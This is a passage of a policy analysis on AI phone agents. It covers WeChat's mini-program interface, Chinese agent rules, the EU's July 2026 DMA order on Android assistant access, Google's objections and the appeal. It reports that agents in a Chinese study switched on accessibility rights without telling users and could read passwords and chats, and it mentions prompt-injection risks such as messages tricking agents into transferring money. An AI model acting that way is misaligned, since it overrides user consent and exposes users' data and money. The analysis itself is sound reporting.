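WeChat gives agents another way to use its services. In June 2026, according to Shenlan Caijing, it began to let AI use mini-programs, the small apps that other companies run inside WeChat. Developers can authorize the AI to use an existing mini-program, or they can write a special interface for it. The first testers included JD.com, Meituan, KFC, the ride service Didi and the travel agency Trip.com. Tencent is also working with phone makers, including Honor, on a system in which the phone's assistant has WeChat's own agent perform certain functions.

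As with Android's AppFunctions, the assistant would see only what the mini-program returned, not the user's chats. The restaurant would also know that an order came through an agent, so it could ask for an extra confirmation. Both sides could keep a record in case of a dispute.

This would meet two of the banks' objections, since a bank could recognize the agent and choose which data to return. It would make liability easier to sort out, but it wouldn't settle who pays or eliminate prompt injection.

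Meituan and Didi both refused to let Doubao operate their apps but joined WeChat's test, so neither objects in principle to an AI placing orders. They may prefer WeChat's approach because it lets them decide what the AI does, or because they would rather deal with Tencent than with ByteDance.

The drawback for users is that the platform decides which functions exist and which assistants may call them. WeChat could offer a function for ordering a meal but none for exporting a chat, and it could admit Honor's assistant but not Doubao. Screen automation has risks, but it lets users do things that no company has thought of or wanted to allow. Sacks describes a similar service from Alipay, which gives agents access to functions inside its mini-programs. If every large platform builds its own service, a user may need a different assistant for each.

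### Chinese standards and official rules

On the day the first Doubao phone came out, an industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, released guidelines on how agents interact with apps. Lv and colleagues report that the guidelines forbid an agent to get around another app's verification measures by simulating a user's behaviour. Taken literally, this would stop an agent from passing a test meant to prove that a human is present, but not necessarily from making ordinary taps in an app that has no such test. Lv and colleagues added that a system of dual authorization would still take time.

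The government followed in May 2026 with a policy document on agents in general. The Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued it, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The text, which Sinocism publishes in Chinese and English, makes safety and reliability a minimum requirement for agents. It calls for tools that can detect, interrupt and block an agent's improper behaviour and recover from it. Eastmoney reports that it also calls for control of agents' permissions.

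The document's passage on standards is closer to WeChat's approach than to Doubao's. It calls for basic standards for the interfaces between agents and software tools or app services, and for promoting a common protocol for connecting agents. It also supports mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. Finance isn't among the examples, although banks have raised some of the most specific complaints about phone agents. The passage sets out work for standards bodies, so it doesn't settle whether Doubao may tap a button in Taobao.

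Sacks summarizes a Chinese study of assistants that rely on accessibility services instead of `INJECT_EVENTS`. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute tested six phones with AI agents and found that the agents turned on accessibility rights without notifying the user. The agents could then read bank card passwords and chat logs and tap the screen. Some phones switched the rights off after the task, but others left them on after hailing a ride. Privacy experts interviewed for the study wanted users to get a notice before an agent uses these rights and a switch to control them. The phones failed even the weaker test of consent, because neither the user nor the app had knowingly agreed.

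Sacks wrote in March 2026 that no rule prevented other phone makers from giving an AI the same permission Doubao had. Several proposals would limit what an agent does with that permission. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University recommends standards, possibly mandatory, requiring an agent to stop at a risky step such as a payment and return control to the user. Others want phones to process chat logs and photo albums on the device instead of sending them to the cloud. An alliance of financial technology companies has published recommendations for agents in financial apps.

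The banker and analysts who spoke to China News Jingwei in October were still asking for common rules on authorization and liability, so the May document evidently hadn't settled these questions for them. For now, an app's right to refuse Doubao depends mainly on ByteDance's protocol, which the company can change.

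## The EU order to open Android to rival assistants

ByteDance could build Doubao into a phone because a manufacturer gave it the necessary rights. A company without such a partner depends on Google, which decides how much access Android gives to assistants that people install themselves. Google also promotes its own assistant, Gemini, so restricting a rival may protect users from an unsafe agent, protect Gemini from competition, or both. For example, Google Play's rule on accessibility services blocks a dangerous way to access other apps, but it also leaves Gemini with abilities that independent developers can't offer.

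On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share those abilities. The order rests on Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach customers. The article obliges Google to let other companies use features Android controls, free of charge and as effectively as Google's own services can. Google may still protect the system's integrity, but only with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified.

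The decision is binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). But it doesn't accuse Google of breaking the law, and this kind of procedure can't end in a fine.

### The 11 features

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a public explanation of the decision, sorts the features into four groups. Google may require certification for five of them:

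| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant gets | Certification allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button or handle | The user can open it from any screen | No |
| | Wake word | The user can call it by voice, even with the display off | No |
| Context | App data stored on the phone | One central place to search data that apps have chosen to share | Yes |
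| | Context-aware intelligence | Material for unprompted suggestions, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| | Ambient data | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Functions that apps declare, including some in Gmail and Calendar | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Operating apps in a virtual window | Yes |
| | System integration | Changing settings such as Bluetooth or brightness | Yes |
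| Resources | Google's on-device models | The same performance that Google's services get | No |
| | Its own on-device models | The same use of the phone's hardware | No |
| | Background execution | Working while the user does something else | No |

The Commission's final list has 11 features, though Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis from the week after the decision, counts 12. The April draft had 13, as the think tank ICLE also notes. The final list dropped one of them, access to Google's own system of proactive suggestions. *Keeping the Gate* treats another, integration with Google's own services, as still a separate feature, renamed "features for access to resources". In the Commission's list, however, that phrase is the heading for the last three features in the table, and access to Google's apps is now part of structured integration.

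The biggest change for phone agents is that rivals would be able to use Computer Control for screen automation. Its limits could make some independent agents safer than they are now, when they use an accessibility service. However, Gemini's list of permitted apps wouldn't apply to them, so a rival might operate a banking app that Google has kept off the list.

According to the Commission's explanation, an assistant can access stored data or declared functions only if both the app and the user agree. For screen automation, the explanation mentions only the user's consent, so a dispute like the one between Doubao and WeChat could arise.

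### Terms and deadlines

Google has to provide the features on all Android devices, including those from other manufacturers, and can't pass the work on to those manufacturers. It may not add cumbersome settings or reserve a feature for the user's default assistant. When Gemini gains a new ability within one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time. Users decide which assistants may use which features.

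The main deadline is the release of Android 18, or 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has another year, until Android 19, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The certification programme starts earlier:

- **1 February 2027:** Google publishes draft terms for consultation.
- **1 May 2027:** Google publishes the final terms and begins to accept applications.
- **Four weeks after an application:** the assistant's developer must have an answer.

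A developer who applied on the first day should therefore know the result about two months before the main deadline.

### How certification works

For the five restricted features, Google may require an assistant to meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity, but Google may not add commercial conditions. Either Google or an independent body, called a trusted certification authority, checks whether the assistant qualifies.

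Wolters Kluwer's analysis quotes some of the conditions from the decision. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have a process for assessing how well the assistant resists them. None of these conditions includes a numerical threshold. A certifier could reasonably read "adequately hardened" as resisting 90% of planted instructions, or 99.9%, and would also have to choose which attacks to test.

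Google also keeps considerable power over the process. It approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant's access if it has consistent evidence that the assistant's practices could cause serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer's analysis objects that the decision doesn't specify how strong this evidence must be, and that Google's automatic systems for disabling harmful apps have produced false alarms before.

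### What changed after the April draft

The April draft would have given all apps equal access to the features, whether the phone maker or the user had installed them, according to the European Commission's *DMA.100220*. It included general provisions on consent, integrity and eligibility, but the certification regime for five features is new.

| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 11 |
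| Access to the most powerful features | Equal for all apps | Google may limit it to certified assistants |
| First deadlines | Early 2027 | August 2027 |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all of them | A public version of the final report on each feature, others only if the Commission asks |

Every change in the table except the first clearly favours Google. The last change will make it harder for rivals to notice early that a feature works worse for them than for Gemini.

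Wolters Kluwer's analysis also finds the certification scheme hard to reconcile with the Commission's March 2025 order to Apple, which covered connected devices such as headphones and watches. There, the Commission held that a gatekeeper can't decide which companies benefit, and that distrust of outsiders is no justification because nobody can verify it. The analysis suggests that the Commission now sees AI agents as a different kind of risk. That would be a sensible reason for the change, since a stranger's text message could trick an agent into transferring money, which isn't a risk with headphones.

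In April, EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) recommended opening ordinary app-level access to everyone and reserving deep system access for products certified under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. The July decision divides access into similar levels but gives Google a much larger role in managing them. The Free Software Foundation Europe is instead concerned that Google has too much control, and its *DMA* (2026) asks the Commission to separate access from Google's developer verification programme, which requires app developers to register with Google and prove their identity.

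### Google's objection

On the day of the decision, Google argued in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants can already use Android's capabilities safely, with phone makers helping to vet them. It said the order gives outside apps powerful permissions without this vetting.

Two of Google's security managers set out the details on 5 August. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, welcome the certification scheme but describe three gaps in it:

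1. Ambient data falls outside the scheme, so any app could ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen.
2. Outside certifiers could approve an assistant without Google or the phone maker having a say.
3. Google must give users a way to bypass certification, which would let any app use screen automation.

The first gap is the most convincing. The Commission restricts context-aware intelligence, which can include the contents of the screen, but leaves the live feed of the same screen unrestricted. An app with that feed couldn't tap anything, but it could read private chats and login codes. The Commission answers that rivals must follow the same rules on consent and user awareness as Google. This should rule out the "hidden" access that Kleidermacher and Liderman warn of, unless Google's own access is hidden too. Users must still decide whether to trust an unfamiliar app to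 watch the screen all day.

The second gap looks smaller than Kleidermacher and Liderman suggest. They write that outside certification would happen "without any oversight by Google", but Google approves the certifiers and can suspend a dangerous assistant afterwards. They want Google to also have the final say before an assistant goes live, which it lacks.

The Commission's public explanation doesn't mention the third gap, the bypass. If the decision does require one, the bypass would weaken the scheme considerably, because scammers are good at talking people through a series of settings. They can already get victims to install malware and switch on an accessibility service this way, as with RatHat. A bypass would therefore mainly give them another route to powers they can already get, but it would come just as Google is narrowing the old route with Advanced Protection.

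Twelve outside experts signed the post in support of its call to consult security professionals. Several work for testing or certification companies, which could gain business from a stricter scheme. Apple (2026) had raised similar concerns in its May response to the draft, warning of accidental audio recording, excessive access to data, and conflicts with EU security law. Apple has the same interest as Google, since it also controls an operating system and has its own assistant. *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) reports that in June Apple said it would not release its new Siri AI in Europe and blamed the Commission.

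### The Commission's reply and the case for equal access

The Commission says the decision contains "robust safeguards", namely user consent and the certification scheme, and that EU law on data protection and product security continues to apply. These laws can deter an established company with an office in Europe, but they do little against a criminal who publishes an app under a false name. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said consumers can be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of the data they share (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*). Nobody, including Google, can promise that for phone agents, because many of the agents that researchers test give data away.

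The economic argument for the order is stronger. In a working paper published shortly before the decision, the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) argues that rivals need access to the operating system equivalent to the gatekeeper's own, and that securing it requires regulation. Ordinary antitrust enforcement proceeds case by case and can take a decade to produce a remedy, whereas the DMA sets obligations in advance. The market is still new, with Gemini's screen automation on sale only since March 2026, and users might settle on whichever assistant came with their phone before a court ruled.

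Equal access also has to cover every stage of the assistant's work. A rival that can see the screen but can't act in apps can still only chat. Even if it can act, it will lose users to an assistant that opens by voice if it takes five taps to open. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone, so an assistant shut out of these features can't easily reach those users another way.

This argument is about competition and doesn't show that equal access is safe. Competition could improve safety if people chose more careful assistants. The differences between models on PhoneSafety are large enough to matter, but buyers can't see them when choosing a product. An assistant that asks fewer questions may well seem better to them.

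### Certification and the phone makers' vetting

Google assumes that phone makers' vetting works well, but doesn't explain in either of its posts what they check. A phone maker knows its hardware and has a reputation to lose. But it also has commercial reasons to admit one partner and refuse another, and one phone maker's approval of Doubao didn't reassure the Chinese banks. Decisions made under published criteria, with a right of appeal, would be easier to challenge than a private deal between two companies.

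Whether certification would be as strict depends on terms that Google hasn't yet had to publish. Any certifier would also have difficulty choosing tests, because prompt injection benchmarks can give opposite results for the same model, so the choice of benchmark could decide who passes. Kleidermacher and Liderman point out that a December 2025 European security standard for AI systems doesn't yet deal with the particular risks of agents. A developer can also replace the model behind an assistant after the test, so a certificate would need regular renewal to be much of a guide to the product people are using.

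Certification could replace the phone makers' vetting for the five restricted features if the tests are demanding and continue after approval. It doesn't cover ambient data, so it can't replace vetting there. It also wouldn't give Google's critics the independence they want. FSFE's *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle is Over Who Controls* (2026) accepts that the security concerns may be real but argues that they don't justify central control by the incumbent where less restrictive options exist.

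### Gemini's own record

SafeBreach's notification attacks suggest that Gemini isn't unusually safe, which weakens Google's case for keeping these features to vetted partners, though Google has since fixed that fault. *Alphabet to Pay $68M Voice-Assistant Settlement* reports that Alphabet also agreed to settle a lawsuit over its older assistant. The suit alleged that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations after mishearing its wake word, which the settlement doesn't prove.

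The benchmarks don't clearly favour Google either, since one Gemini model did worst in *MobileWorldSafety* and another did best against the malicious apps that Wu, Peng and colleagues built. These tests used Google's models without the app list, virtual window and classifiers that protect Gemini on a phone. Those protections may make the product considerably safer than the model alone, but nobody has published a test comparing it with a rival that has the same access, and no such rival exists yet on ordinary phones.

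Colville concedes that a more open system gives attackers more opportunities but argues that desktop computers have let users install powerful software for decades without a general breakdown in security. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because phones adopted the app sandbox and strict permissions to avoid problems common on desktops. His point about conflicts of interest is harder to dismiss. Gemini's faults weaken the claim that Google's control is a sufficient safeguard, though they don't make an unknown assistant safe.

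### The court challenge

On 28 September 2026, Alphabet and its subsidiary Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part (case T-639/26). Google argues that the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

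The "irreversible harm" in that headline refers to a separate order to share search data, which Google is also challenging. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) attributes the phrase to a Google competition director who was talking about people's medical and relationship questions, not about assistants that operate apps.

The court had not ruled by 2 December, when Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, still listed the decision as under appeal and recorded no later step. Challenging a Commission decision before the General Court doesn't automatically suspend it, so Google must still publish its draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 unless the court orders otherwise.
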